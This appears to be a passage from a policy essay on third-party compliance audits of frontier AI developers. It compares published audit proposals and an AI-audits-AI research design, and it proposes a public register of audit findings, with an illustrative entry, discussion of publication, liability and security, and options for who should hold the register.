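*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. The board and senior managers would normally receive a detailed report, and bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could receive a similar one. Employees could read a lightly redacted copy under a non-disclosure agreement. Giving employees access could help with disputed findings, because they may notice when management's reply is wrong.

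A company could tell the public nothing, announce that a review had taken place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned corrections. The researchers combine their options into three packages. Even in the "comprehensive" one, the public gets only the summary, while government bodies, industry groups and large customers would receive the details privately. The reviewer could write the summary to reduce suspicion that the company had left out unfavorable findings.

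Homewood and colleagues also consider whether a company should delay a release until it complies with its framework in "key areas". In their version of this rule, the company could decide where it falls short by choosing which of the reviewer's findings to accept, so it could avoid a delay by disputing the finding that would have caused one. Only the reviewer would need an appeal under this arrangement, and the researchers don't propose one.

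### Disputes in AI-run research

*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) presents a software design with stricter record-keeping, though it audits research done by AI systems rather than auditing companies. One developer's AI does the research, and another developer's AI checks each step against a rulebook written by a person. If the person in charge disputes a finding, it returns once to the auditing AI, which either upholds it or withdraws it and logs the reason. A dispute that is still unresolved after a set number of rounds goes to a human to decide.

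The software logs each report, dispute and ruling, and neither AI can write in the other's records. In one chemistry project that used a variant of the design, ten of 23 numbered findings came up in more than one check. Numbering the findings made repeats easy to count, whereas readers of METR's reviews have to match old and new findings by their wording.

### The five kinds of open finding

The proposals for auditing companies cover some kinds of open finding much better than others.

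| Why the finding is open | Brundage and colleagues | Bodkin and colleagues | Homewood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disputes the facts or reasoning | Comments on the draft, then arbitration | Correction request, then appeal | No appeal; the company may act only on findings it accepts |
| The company disputes the severity | Same procedure, but few agreed criteria | Appeal against the grade | No appeal |
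| The company accepts the risk | The board sees the full report | Not possible after a failure | The company decides beforehand which failures would delay a release |
| Nobody has checked the fix | Continuous monitoring may catch it | Restrictions last until the auditors confirm the fix | The next review, usually a year later |
| The company objects to publication | Arbitration over redactions | The report is as confidential as the work it covers | The company chooses how much to disclose |

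The proposals are weakest on accepted risk. An arbitrator has nothing to decide when both sides agree that a problem exists, and a full report to the board achieves little if nobody has to raise the matter again.

### An illustrative register entry

A register would keep each finding, the company's reply and any later change in one place. The closest published idea is a public "assurance tracker" that Brundage and colleagues describe in one sentence. It would show each company's policies, the rules that apply to it, its lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. They don't mention listing individual findings.

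OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report which claim they tested, on what system, with what budget, and how they checked that the result was valid. It contains no procedure for a result that the developer rejects, so a register would also have to record what happened after the rejection.

The illustrative entry below is based on METR's finding about the answer scale in Anthropic's staff survey. Its identifier is invented, and fields are blank where no public answer is known.

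| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EXAMPLE-2026-001 |
| Auditor | METR |
| Document reviewed | Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, section on automated research |
| Claim affected | Claude Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields |
| Finding | The survey's lowest answer, "<50% chance", is too broad to establish a very low risk |
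| Evidence | Survey questions that Anthropic gave the auditor privately |
| Severity according to the auditor | Significant: adds meaningful uncertainty but doesn't affect the report's key conclusion |
| Severity according to the developer | |
| Recommended correction | Add an answer such as "<1% chance", or accept any percentage |
| Developer's reply | |
| Responsible officer | |
| Next recipient | |
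| Review date | |
| Status | Open on 8 May 2026 |
| History of changes | 27 April 2026: auditor sends the finished review to Anthropic. 8 May 2026: auditor publishes it |

METR supplied nearly everything in the filled rows. Anthropic would have to supply most of the rest, and may well already have the answers. The register's operator could send Anthropic the entry with a deadline for its reply. If Anthropic missed the deadline, the entry should say so, for example "no reply by 1 July", because a blank field could also mean that nobody had asked.

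If Anthropic then answered that its next survey would include a "<1%" option, the entry would stay open until METR had seen that survey. The new option wouldn't change the answers from February, so the entry would have to make clear that the company had improved its method but not the evidence for Opus 4.6. When a company replaces a model, linking the old entry to the one for the next model would be better than marking all the old findings as out of date, because a company can reuse a weak survey.

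### The case for and against publication

The dispute between X and FTI shows why a register would help. If FTI's findings had been numbered public entries, X's next auditor, BDO, would have had to state what had happened to each one, or readers could have noticed any it left out. Developers could also benefit, because their replies and fixes would appear alongside the criticism.

The main objection is that a public register could put open companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic would have a long list of findings, largely because it let METR publish detailed reviews, while a company that had never admitted an outside reviewer would have none. The register could reduce this unfairness by listing every audit with its scope and level of access, and by marking empty pages "no audits" so that readers don't mistake them for perfect records.

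If investors compared companies' totals of significant findings, a company would also have more reason to press its auditor to call a finding minor, or to settle it before the first written draft. A register can't prevent this, but an oversight body that inspected auditors' working papers could look for it.

A public entry can usually omit trade secrets. The survey entry contains none, and a company can name the officer responsible for a finding without revealing how it trains its models. Some findings are harder to publish. Even one sentence about what a monitoring system fails to detect could help an attacker, so the public entry might give only the grade, the owner and the date when the details will be published.

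The confidential evidence is a bigger problem, because a central store of full audit files would hold the unrepaired weaknesses of every leading AI developer and be an extremely attractive target for attackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. It would be safer to leave the files with the auditors and companies and keep only a digital fingerprint of each file in the register. This is a short code, calculated from the file's contents, that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Dong and Chen use such codes in their design. A fingerprint can't stop a company from destroying a file, so the contract would still need a minimum retention period.

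**Liability.** A company that knows of a danger and does too little about it may be negligent, and Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can supply the proof. Lawyers might therefore advise against written audits, or suggest that a law firm conduct them, because the law often keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. But a court can already order a company to produce an ordinary audit report. A public register would mainly help injured people learn that there was a report to ask for. Companies' dislike of that is understandable, but it doesn't justify keeping the public from knowing that a warning exists.

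Brundage and colleagues worry that a company could sue an auditor over an honest finding that hurt its sales or share price, and that auditors, who have much less money than their clients, would turn down work on the riskiest systems. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. The protection should be narrow enough that someone remains liable when an AI system causes harm. The operator of a register would probably need similar protection.

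Auditors sometimes make mistakes, and a mistaken finding in a permanent register could damage a company for years. The auditor should correct such an entry by adding a dated line that withdraws the finding and explains why. Deleting the entry would be kinder to the company but would hide the mistake from anyone judging the auditor. Withdrawn findings should not count towards a company's total.

### Who should hold the register

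A company shouldn't hold the only register of findings against itself, since it could quietly edit or remove them. Auditors are a better choice, and METR already keeps superseded reviews online. But each auditor would cover only its own findings, and a small nonprofit can lose its funding or its website.

An association such as AI Evaluator Forum could combine the entries of many auditors. But its members depend on developers for access, and critics already question how independent they are of one another. A government agency could demand replies, which none of the other possible hosts can do, but companies might tell auditors less if a regulator ran the register. Governments also change, and an official oversight body can suddenly lose its leadership, as the dismissal of the inspectors general showed.

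The "auditor of auditors" would probably be the best body to hold the register, because it would have authority over auditors and wouldn't depend on any developer's goodwill. It doesn't exist, and Brundage and colleagues expect that the necessary laws may take time.

Auditors could start a register themselves by numbering their findings, using a common format and depositing copies with a university library or public archive. This would cost them very little. Their contracts would need one new term, allowing them to publish each finding's number, grade and status even when the developer keeps the rest confidential.
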